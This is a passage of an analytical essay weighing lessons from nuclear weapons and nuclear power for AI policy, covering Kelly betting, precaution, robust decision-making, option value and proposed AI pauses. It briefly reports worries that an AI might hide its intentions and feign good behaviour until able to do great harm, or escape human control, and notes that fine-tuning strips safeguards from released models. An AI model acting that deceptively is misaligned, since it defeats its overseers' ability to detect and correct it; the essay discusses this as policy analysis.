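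A careful campaigner could have foreseen the harm by 1979, when a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Ten years earlier, it would have been much harder to foresee. One of Aaronson's readers thought most of the campaigners had expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway.

Aaronson disagreed "for now" with people who wanted to shut everything down, but he warned against certainty in general. He even weakened his own example by imagining that global warming might prevent another ice age, in which case the campaigners would have saved civilization after all. He also accepted governments' decision in the 1960s not to normalize the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as redirecting rivers or deflecting asteroids, because nuclear weapons kill millions of people.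 As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. His argument therefore depends on whether AI is more like a reactor or a bomb, and he was judging the chatbots of early 2023.

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and said that caution had also done harm in housing and medical research. But he denied that the lesson applies to an AI that could destroy the world. He based his argument on a rule for gamblers that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956.

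Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet any part of it each day on a coin flip. You guess correctly 75 percent of the time, and a correct guess doubles your stake. If you bet everything every day, you will have about $7,600 on average after five days, but there is a 76 percent chance that you will have nothing. After twenty days, the chance that you have anything left is about 0.3 percent. Kelly's rule for an even bet like this one is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 0.75 − 0.25, which is half your money. With fifteen wins in twenty days, you would then have

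$1,000 × 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ $13,700.

Alexander thinks that technology in general is a very good bet, and that society should keep taking that bet as long as it can survive losing. More nuclear power might have meant one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, which the world would have survived. A technology that could kill everyone does not meet that condition. If society developed ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, most people would still be safe and rich, but with ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone was alive would be 1 in 1,024.

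That comparison depends heavily on the even odds. If each of the ten had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 90 percent. That is still an appalling risk, but it is not near-certain death. People who disagree about AI disagree mostly about how likely it is to kill everyone.

Kelly's rule can also support the other side. Companies develop AI one model at a time, so they could make a small bet, look at the result and then decide how much to risk on the next. This works only if they can tell when a result is bad. Alexander worries that a faulty AI would pretend to work well until it was in a position to do great harm, and that there might be millions of copies before anyone noticed.

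A more awkward problem for Alexander is that opponents of nuclear power could have used his argument. They feared that reactors would help more countries get the bomb, and that one of those countries would start a nuclear war. The evidence on whether civilian aid spreads weapons is mixed, so it isn't obvious that the world could always have recovered from losing a bet on nuclear power. Alexander began with a different argument, that people may judge a technology on its own features as well as on the record of earlier ones. If Osama bin Laden had opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, the fact that science usually turns out well would not have obliged anyone to let him continue. Alexander then conceded that opponents of any technology may have a story about why it is a special case, so he turned to the betting argument. But the betting argument needs such a story too, because someone has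 to decide which technologies put everything at risk.

### If a stalled technology is only a loss

Jeffrey Heninger accepts that regulation stopped the growth of American nuclear power but doubts that the consequences were so terrible. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, but it has supplied only about 20 percent since the late 1980s. The rest of the economy kept growing, though probably a little more slowly than it would have otherwise. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would complete almost no newly started reactors until 2023. That person might have guessed that only a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state could cause such a failure.

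Heninger is answering people who think that stopping AI for a long time would lead to death or dystopia. One of them is Alexander, who, despite his argument about bets, had estimated a more than 50 percent chance of such a future within a century without AI. Others feared that only a worldwide police state could enforce a ban. Heninger replies that societies have restrained several alarming technologies with ordinary institutions. For example, opposition has prevented even research on deliberately altering the climate, and regulators have almost eliminated medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose. He includes one failure, the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons after it signed a treaty against them.

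His reply works well against predictions of collapse, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because a very large loss can go unnoticed when nobody can identify the people who died of it. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's closures caused over a thousand extra deaths a year, yet life in Germany went on as usual. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so 2023 is early to conclude that the loss was no catastrophe.

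Reactors also had substitutes. When a utility cancelled one, its customers still got electricity, because coal and gas plants could supply it. If AI would have cured a disease that nothing else could cure, there would be no substitute for that cure. But stopping AI would also prevent any disaster it would have caused, and Heninger thinks that avoiding extinction is worth giving up a good deal of ordinary progress. Most of the pauses he describes have lasted about fifty years, so they provide little evidence about permanent bans.

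Aaronson and Heninger mostly agree about what happened to reactors. They disagree about how large a risk from AI would justify accepting a similar loss again, and the history of reactors provides no evidence on that question.

### How alike the two technologies are

Several writers think the comparison itself does harm. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to an "IAEA for AI". It describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel whose members sell nuclear materials for peaceful use and deny them to anyone who wants a bomb. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences, and concludes that the differences matter more. The table compares five features and shows how each affects the lessons people draw.

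| Feature | Atomic energy | AI | Effect on the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Training needs advanced chips, but anyone can copy a finished model | Weakens the lesson that controlling materials stops the spread |
| Who builds it | Governments built the bombs, and utilities built most American reactors | Mostly private companies | Weakens lessons from arms treaties more than lessons from reactor licensing |
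| Visibility of harm | Hiroshima was obvious at once | Much of the harm would come through what users do | Weakens the hope that one shock will produce good rules |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, which has other sources | Uses in nearly every industry | Strengthens the warning about overregulation |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure material and examine large plants | Inspectors could track chips but not copies | Weakens lessons about stopping the spread more than lessons about limiting who builds the largest models |

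The first row is less clear-cut than it looks. Groves failed to corner the world's uranium because it turned out to be fairly common. Countries that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons later focused on controlling the machinery for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. But in the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

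Chips may be about as easy to control as that machinery was, at least for a while. AI Frontiers notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. It still predicts that controls will fail, because smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese companies may catch up, and better algorithms could reduce the need for chips. Heninger sees the same concentrated supply chain as a reason to think regulation is feasible. Smuggling costs money and slows people down, so the evidence is compatible with controls that delay rivals by some years, as American secrecy delayed the British bomb, but it is much harder to reconcile with permanent control.

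Once an AI model has been trained, its spread is much harder to stop than that of nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero point out that intelligence agencies can notice a country moving reactors, fuel and scientists across a border, whereas almost nothing can stop the spread of a model once a company has released it openly. Users can also remove many of its safeguards cheaply by training it a little more. The nearest atomic parallel is the Smyth Report, which no government could have recalled after 1945, although its readers still had to build the factories needed to make a bomb.

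Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A treaty between governments would therefore not bind the builders directly, whereas it would have bound Los Alamos. But governments routinely license private companies, and American utilities had to satisfy the NRC. Reactors are thus a better precedent than the bomb for national regulation of AI, whether one thinks the NRC did its job well or stifled the industry.

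The president of the United States alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and Gibbons finds it useful to compare this power with that of the heads of AI companies, since in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions of others. But a president would be ordering the harm, while a company that releases a dangerous model makes it possible for strangers to do harm. Requiring two people to approve each decision could prevent a rash nuclear attack, but it would not stop someone who wants to use a released model to make a virus.

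According to AI Frontiers, nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI can be useful in almost any industry. Strict rules on AI could therefore prevent far more civilian benefit than strict rules on reactors did. They would also be harder to keep in place, because every industry that uses AI has a reason to oppose them.

Klyman and Piliero also think nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, since a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists find drugs might help someone else make a nerve agent. Röhrlich answers that most crises over the spread of the bomb were arguments about where the line was. The history of 1946 supports her. Oppenheimer and the other consultants rejected a system based on inspection alone because peaceful and military uses overlapped. Diplomats and engineers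 drew the line over the following decades, and they may yet draw one for AI, although this is harder to do for software.

AI Frontiers also claims that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI becomes useful by degrees. The point about nuclear weapons is roughly true of North Korea today, but it was not true of the United States at the end of 1946, when it had far fewer bombs than its planners wanted. If the advantage from AI does grow by degrees, there may be no single moment after which an agreement comes too late, which weakens the case for hurrying. But AI Frontiers allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could give its creator a lasting lead, which would make the comparison with 1945 closer.

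People who reject the comparison between AI and the bomb disagree about policy. AI Frontiers proposes that existing bodies, such as those that regulate drugs and aviation, set standards for AI in their own fields. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about behavior, like the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Gibbons wants to give the American government time to deal with the threats. Even if AI is unlike the bomb, it may still be dangerous and may need at least as much regulation.

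### How one record supports opposite lessons

Anyone who uses nuclear history as evidence has to choose an episode and a date at which to stop counting its effects, and has to guess what would have happened otherwise. The two rows in each pair below differ only in that guess.

| Episode | Counting stops in | Assumed alternative | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on international control | 1949 | A better offer would have brought agreement | Make a generous offer early |
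| Talks on international control | 1949 | No offer would have brought agreement | Don't rely on a treaty |
| Spread of weapons | 2026 | Without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 25 countries have the bomb | Treaties work |
| Spread of weapons | 2026 | Without it, nine or ten countries have the bomb | Treaties add little |
| American reactors | 2023 | Looser rules bring cheap, clean power | Regulate lightly |
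| American reactors | 2023 | Looser rules bring another serious accident and no new orders | Strict rules protect an industry |

Some rows are more plausible than others. The documents favor the second row for the talks of 1946, but they cannot establish it for the earlier options. Counting nuclear powers does not show whether the third row or the fourth is right. Good evidence that American rules raised the cost of reactors supports the fifth row. The evidence that looser rules alone would have brought cheap power is much weaker. The sixth row is mostly conjecture, because nobody has measured how many accidents the rules prevented.

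Judging a policy at a different date can also reverse its lesson. In August 1948 American secrecy seemed to be working, and the CIA expected it to work for years more. But in September 1949 Truman announced that the American nuclear monopoly was over. Germany's reactor closures look worse after the gas shortage of 2022, but a serious accident at a reactor that had stayed open could have made them look wise. If a nuclear war broke out next year, a system of control that has seemed successful for eighty years would look as if it had been bound to fail.

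The choice of episode probably matters most, because people often make it without noticing. Atomic weapons and atomic power came from the same discoveries, and for decades the same American commission was responsible for both. Governments restrained both to some extent. Most people are glad they restrained weapons, and many now regret that they restrained reactors, so an advocate can accurately cite either a good or a bad example of restraint. People who already fear AI will tend to think of Hiroshima, while those who are excited by it will tend to think of nuclear power stations that were never built.

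### A short test for a historical argument

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended listing the likenesses and differences before accepting any comparison. They also recommended asking "Alexander's question", named after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health. In 1976, American officials were planning to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that reminded them of the deadly influenza of 1918, and Alexander asked what new information would change their minds. They had no good answer and went ahead, and the epidemic never came. According to War on the Rocks, Neustadt and May called several of their cases "horror stories" but regarded the handling of the Cuban missile crisis as a success.

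Their advice, together with the research on counterfactuals, suggests five questions to ask of anyone who draws a lesson about AI from nuclear history:

1. Why this episode, and what would the argument look like with weapons in place of power, or power in place of weapons?
2. What would have happened otherwise, and what evidence is there for that apart from the theory it supports?
3. Does the lesson survive if one stops counting ten years earlier or later?
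4. Which differences between the technologies weaken the lesson, and which strengthen it?
5. What discovery about the past, or about AI, would make the speaker give the lesson up?

Anyone answering the second question should give each alternative a rough probability and check that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Otherwise the most vivid alternative will tend to get too high a probability, as it did with the experts who imagined the missile crisis going wrong.

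Aaronson's argument is rather strong on the third question, since he raised the problem himself, and fairly strong on the first, since he discussed weapons too. It is weaker on the second, because he treats the campaigners as the cause of the expense, although some of it would have arisen without them. The fifth question is the easiest for him to answer, because he said he would think differently about AI that had begun to do serious harm.

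The argument for early control is strong on the first question if its supporters admit that they are talking about weapons and not about chatbots in general. It is weak on the second, because there is so little evidence that a better offer would have worked in 1946. Its supporters could answer the fifth by saying what would persuade them that a treaty on AI was hopeless. If no refusal from Beijing or Washington would persuade them, their confidence does not come from the history of 1946, and they would do better to give their actual reasons.

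## Choosing a policy when its long-run sign is unknown

A legislator can put all five questions to both sides, find neither side convincing, and still have to vote on an AI bill next week. Truman's advisers had much the same problem in September 1945. Not knowing how a policy will turn out isn't by itself a reason for the government to leave things alone or to forbid anything that might be dangerous, though people often conclude one or the other.

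### Doing nothing has unknown effects too

A policy's long-run sign depends on whether its long-run effects are better or worse than those of an alternative, which is often doing nothing. If nobody knows which is better, that uncertainty doesn't favor doing nothing. An adviser who opposes an offer to Moscow only because no one can know where it will lead has given an equally good argument against withholding it.

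This is easy to forget because people tend to prefer whatever they already have. For *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991), Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo surveyed Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with frequent power cuts. About 60 percent of those with reliable service ranked their own service first, as did about 58 percent of those with frequent cuts. Only 6 percent of the customers with reliable service preferred the less reliable service at rates 30 percent lower, and only 6 percent of those with frequent cuts wanted to pay 30 percent more for reliability.

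Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is about the best one. If they can't, they may be attached to the way things are.

Many people think, for example, that slowing down AI development and speeding it up would both be mistakes. The present speed depends on chip prices and the mood of investors, and nobody chose it because it was safe, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were the best speed.

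The test only shifts the burden of proof. A cook who wants the oven neither hotter nor cooler may have a good recipe. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep a quantity where it is, including the disruption a change would cause. In 1945, though, there was little reason to think the existing amount of secrecy was right, because Groves and a few others had set it in a hurry when they decided what to put in the Smyth Report.

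### Precaution

The precautionary principle is a popular rule for acting under uncertainty. In its strict form, it forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version is useless because it forbids every option. For example, it forbids building a nuclear reactor because the reactor might melt down, but it also forbids not building one because that might mean burning coal, which kills people.

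Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They worry about dangers they can easily picture and about losing what they have, and they tend to assume that nature is safer than technology. A German voter in March 2011 could easily picture the accident at Fukushima, but not the deaths that slightly more air pollution would cause.

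Weaker versions avoid the contradiction. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that the European Union's version weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. That comparison is sensible, but it is hardly a separate rule, since it requires the same estimates that people lacked.

Another version applies only to catastrophes. If human extinction is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. If either choice could lead to extinction, calling extinction infinitely bad doesn't help us choose between them. We still have to work out which choice makes extinction more likely, which was the original question. Stimson and the advocates of preventive war, for example, were both trying to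 avoid a catastrophe.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite conclusion from uncertainty in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023). He pointed out that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change. Printing helped to produce the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of such a technology, so he recommends "radical agnosticism" in response to warnings about AI. He considers every specific future unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone.

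Cowen expects the objection that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land. He replies that Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with their country dominant and no truly radical new technology, and that this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI, since Americans may as well get something in return for losing that calm.

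Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, but the uncertainty would not be reassuring.

Alexander tried three ways of repairing Cowen's argument. The first is to say that disasters that kill everyone are so rare that we need strong evidence before expecting one. But the rate depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has caused human extinction, while in Alexander's telling, each of about a dozen more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. The second is to count extinction as one possibility among a hundred and so give it a 1 percent chance. By that reasoning,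 anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third is to treat a danger as zero until someone proves it, as some doctors did in early 2020 with the spread of the new coronavirus between people.

These objections are right, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 percent. This is the principle of indifference again, and it depends on how one divides up the possibilities, just as the list of aliens does. Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for AI. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent after thinking about it at length, and he wanted Cowen to give a number too.

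Cowen isn't really agnostic either. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and hopes it will prolong American dominance. His case for going ahead relies mostly on these medium-term predictions. If he is right that the calm is over, doing nothing isn't safe, but going ahead more slowly might still be better.

His better point is that a person who argues about the future for long enough will tend to grow gloomier, because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how millions of people would adapt and keep things going. Tetlock and Lebow found something similar when experts imagined violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis in detail. This is a reason to distrust some high estimates of danger, but not to replace them with very low ones.

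### Acting on the nearer effects

If neither caution nor boldness is the better default, one could ignore the effects nobody can predict. Ege Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu recommended roughly this in a 2025 interview with Patel. Erdil would discount the distant future because he thinks it is too hard to tell how our actions will affect the people who live then, not because he thinks those people matter less.

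Besiroglu takes up the economist Robin Hanson's question of what someone in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, could have done to make today's world better. Besiroglu finds it hard to think of anything, and expects far more change between now and when technology stops advancing than there has been since the 1500s.

Patel suggested the British campaigners against slavery in the 1700s as an example of people with lasting influence. Erdil doubted that they caused slavery to end, because Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without any pressure from Britain. He thinks that a few things, such as which languages and religions spread, depend on what particular people did long ago, but that most of how people live depends on what is efficient at the time. If the nuclear arms race also depended little on what particular people did, as Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the 1946 talks suggests,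 then Truman's choice mattered less, for good or ill, than his advisers believed.

The rule's weakness is that near effects can be hard to predict too. The British forecast of deaths from bombing, which Erdil cited, looked only weeks ahead. Erdil's own estimate of a near effect is also doubtful. He said each year's delay in automating the economy might lead to the deaths of 100 million or more people now alive. Only about 60 million people die worldwide each year, so even if AI abolished death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would not cause that many deaths.

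Patel's main reply was that the present differs from the year 1500 because, if AI will transform the world within a few years, people only have to influence those years, not events a thousand years from now. Erdil agreed that people now have much more influence than usual, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but thought their influence could still be very small.

A low amount of influence might be enough, though. Suppose a policy changes the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, for better or worse. If its supporters have a 55 percent chance of being right about the direction, the expected gain is

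8,000 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 800 lives.

If people have a 50 percent chance of pushing in the right direction, their expected gain is zero, however much influence they have. Erdil's argument is therefore strongest when it is about direction. Patel's reply shows that more is at stake at some moments than at others, but not that people at those moments can tell which way they are pushing. Truman's advisers disagreed about the direction even though they were living through about as clear a turning point as history offers.

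### Policies that do fairly well in many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed testing each policy against a great many plausible futures. Planners usually predict one future and look for the best policy for it. Lempert and his colleagues use a computer to generate the futures, then calculate each policy's regret in each one, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. They look for a policy whose regret is small in most of the futures, search for futures in which it fails badly, change the policy to cope with those, and try again.

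The method is easy to apply by hand to the choices of 1945. The scores below are invented. Higher scores are better, and the number in brackets is the regret.

| Policy | Moscow would keep a bargain | Moscow would refuse one | Moscow would sign and cheat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson's direct offer | 100 (0) | 40 (5) | 20 (25) | 25 |
| Bush's step-by-step plan | 85 (15) | 42 (3) | 40 (5) | 15 |
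| Secrecy | 50 (50) | 45 (0) | 45 (0) | 50 |

Bush's plan is close to the best policy in all three futures, though it is not the best in any of them. The main advantage of this method is that people who can't agree on probabilities can sometimes still agree on a policy. Vinson and Stimson, for example, could both have accepted Bush's plan without settling their disagreement about the Soviets.

The result depends on which futures the planners include. If they add a fourth, in which the information Bush wanted to share helps Moscow win a war, the ranking can change. If secrecy scores 40 in that future and the other two policies score −20, those two each have a regret of 60, and secrecy now has the smallest maximum regret. A computer can vary the numbers in a model thousands of times, but it won't add a possibility the modelers have never heard of, such as nuclear winter.

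Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad defend the approach in *Tough enough?* (2022) but take two objections seriously. One is that it may rely on probabilities after all. Doing well in 90 percent of the simulated futures is impressive only if those futures are about equally likely, and the planners began by saying they didn't know how likely any of them were. Alexander's list of aliens had the same fault. In the table, Stimson's offer comes within ten points of the best policy in two futures out of three. If we split the last column into cheating at mines, at factories and at laboratories, without changing anything about Moscow, the offer comes that close in only two out of five.

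The other objection is that planners should look for the best policy and not settle for one that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad reply partly by comparing the choice to an election. When voters disagree deeply, there is some reason to choose a candidate whom most of them find acceptable, even if few would rank that candidate first.

### Keeping options open

Lempert and colleagues found that policies often did better when planners could change them as they learned more. Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open, which they call option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, a decision that can be postponed but not reversed once the land is developed. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of that option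 against developing now, even if they are indifferent to risk.

For example, suppose a dam would flood a valley. The dam is worth 100 if demand for electricity turns out to be high, and −80 if demand turns out to be low, because the valley would then have been worth more as it was. High and low demand are equally likely. Everyone will know which it is in five years, but building the dam late reduces its value by 15.

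| Choice | Demand is high | Demand is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, permanently | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Build now, with removal possible for a total loss of 20 | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Wait, learn the demand, then decide | 85 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build anyway | 85 | −95 | −5 |

Waiting is worth four times as much as building the permanent dam now, even though building looks worthwhile on its own. But if the town can remove the dam, waiting is hardly better than building, and if nobody learns anything in the five years, waiting is a waste. Option value therefore requires both a choice that is hard to undo and useful information on its way.

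The case for waiting also requires that the chance to build still exist after five years. Suppose the only company able to build the dam might close in that time, which would make waiting as irreversible as building. If *q* is the probability that the company survives, waiting is worth 42.5*q*, which beats building now only if *q* is more than about 24 percent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

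Evidence that a pause on AI is needed may come too late, as the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026) suggests. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay that opposes a pause, argues that AI will account for a growing share of economic growth, until stopping it would be like stopping technology itself. It compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. If that is right, a pause will cost more the longer governments wait for evidence that they need one.

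Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that are easy to correct. Winter and Bullock apply similar advice to AI regulation. They think governments should avoid strict rules for now, because rules are hard to remove and regulators are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But governments can't just wait, because it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing AI models.

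Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to prepare to regulate. Companies would have to report on their most advanced models, the law would protect employees who reported dangers, and agencies would learn to test models themselves. The burden on companies could be very small. Under one abandoned American proposal, they say, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. A 2024 California bill, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

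Because the stakes are so high, they would have governments spend almost any amount on this, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being wasted. Most of the list is hard to object to, but it may not keep every option equally open. An agency with staff, information and flexible powers is likely to use them, as critics of the NRC would point out, and Winter and Bullock themselves stress that regulation is hard to undo. Someone who fears fast progress will have the opposite worry, that a government could be well informed and still lack the power to prevent a disaster.

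The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to slow AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) calls this "building the brakes". If in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing AI down, then a society that can't do so has in effect planned to die in those cases. Carlsmith admits that brakes could also do net harm. An international system strong enough to stop AI might concentrate power in very few hands, and badly designed restraint might help authoritarian governments get ahead.

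### Whether a pause on AI could be undone

Supporters of a pause on AI often argue that it keeps options open, because developers can resume after a pause but nobody can recall an AI that has escaped human control. Opponents deny that a pause is so easy to undo.

Matthew Barnett argued against moratoria in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Some end quickly, he noted, like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, but others turn into lasting bans, as with human cloning. The German government's March 2011 order to stop its older reactors was supposed to last three months, but the shutdown became permanent. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

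Barnett had reasons specific to AI for expecting a pause to last. If companies had to prove a system safe before the pause could end, they might need decades, because nobody knows how to rule out that an AI is hiding its intentions. Computers would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap forward when it ended, and that prospect would frighten governments into extending it. He also thinks that enforcing a very long pause would probably require a worldwide police state, which could do permanent damage because the habits it created might outlast it, as the effects of communist rule on East German politics have outlasted the Berlin Wall.

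One of his examples, the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history that October, and the United States resumed testing too. He says governments later made the moratorium permanent in the treaty of 1963, but that lasting ban came from a new negotiation after the pause had collapsed.

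Barnett's two main worries are also in some tension. He calculates that even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might bring the price back down within about a decade. A pause that weakened this fast would not be permanent unless governments did set up the police state.

The same problem affects a newer argument. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge wave of investment. On this account, a pause would make investors lose confidence and end the wave, and AI would probably enter a "winter" in which only the chips kept improving. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction.

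But if chips keep improving, progress is only delayed. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in twenty-five years, and a rich enthusiast could pay for it. This supports wolajacy's fear for people alive now, many of whom would die during a delay of decades, but not the fear that the chance would never return.

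Katja Grace, an AI researcher, finds it strange to worry that an AI pause would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She thinks those who fear a permanent pause trust only themselves, and no one who comes later, to decide well.

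Grace is probably right that a pause would not be extremely long, but the history of nuclear power suggests that it could still be long. American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, even though electricity was clearly useful.

The dam example helps to show that Grace and wolajacy disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is. In the original example, waiting was better if the chance of being able to build later was above 24 percent. If the bad outcome were −20 instead of −80, building now would be worth 40, and waiting would be better only if that chance were above 94 percent. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can support a pause despite a serious risk that development never restarts, while someone who thinks the danger is moderate would need to be nearly certain that it will. More evidence about old moratoria would therefore not settle the disagreement.

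People might not learn much during a pause. Erdil told Patel that twenty years of safety research with today's computing power would achieve little, because researchers in 2016 could not have made today's discoveries with the computers they had. If so, a pause resembles the last row of the dam table. But governments might still learn something that doesn't depend on more computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Perhaps within months, everyone would know more about what China would accept. Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

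Some proposals try to make a pause easier to undo. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes one in which a single company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't join. There would be no law for anyone to extend, and the company would keep its people and much of its income, which partly answers both Barnett and wolajacy. But, as Irving says, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

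### What each rule would have recommended in 1945

The bomb had already changed things by September 1945, so Truman could not choose to leave them as they were. Strict precaution would have ruled out both Stimson's offer, which might bring a Soviet bomb sooner, and secrecy, which might start an arms race.

An adviser who looked only at the nearer effects would probably have recommended secrecy and a domestic law. The adviser could predict fairly safely that the public and Congress would object to sharing the secret, and that a few more months of silence would do no visible harm. But the adviser would have left out the effect that worried Stimson most, Soviet leaders' resentment of the silence, because nobody could predict how strong it would become.

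Someone looking for a robust policy would have leaned toward Bush's plan, because each step gave the Americans a chance to see how Moscow behaved before they risked more. Truman and Byrnes preferred it, and it was a reasonable choice given what people knew then. But Soviet spies had already taken much of what the early steps would have revealed, which made those steps less dangerous and also less valuable as an offer.

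Option value counts heavily against preventive war, which nobody could have undone, and also against publishing how to make a bomb. But the United States could have reversed much of what Stimson proposed if Moscow cheated, by restarting its bomb factories and unlocking any bombs it had impounded. The American program would have lost some momentum, much as wolajacy fears for AI, but many of the scientists left Los Alamos after the war anyway, and the laboratory recovered. So an adviser who wanted to keep options open could have supported most of Stimson's offer while holding back the manufacturing details.

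The same adviser might have supported Krug's six-month wait. The experts estimated that the monopoly would last four to twenty years, so the delay would have used up between a fortieth and an eighth of it. In return, the Cabinet would have learned something, as Byrnes already had at the London conference by early October. Stimson objected that Soviet distrust would harden in the meantime, and nobody could say how quickly.

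Setting up a system to detect foreign atomic tests in 1945 would have been cheap, and useful whichever of them was right. The United States had no standing system then. The Air Force got the job only in September 1947, and its network was still new when it picked up traces of the Soviet test two years later. Starting in 1945 would not have committed Truman to either secrecy or sharing, and it would have given him a better chance of knowing when the monopoly ended. He would still have had to decide what to offer Moscow before then.
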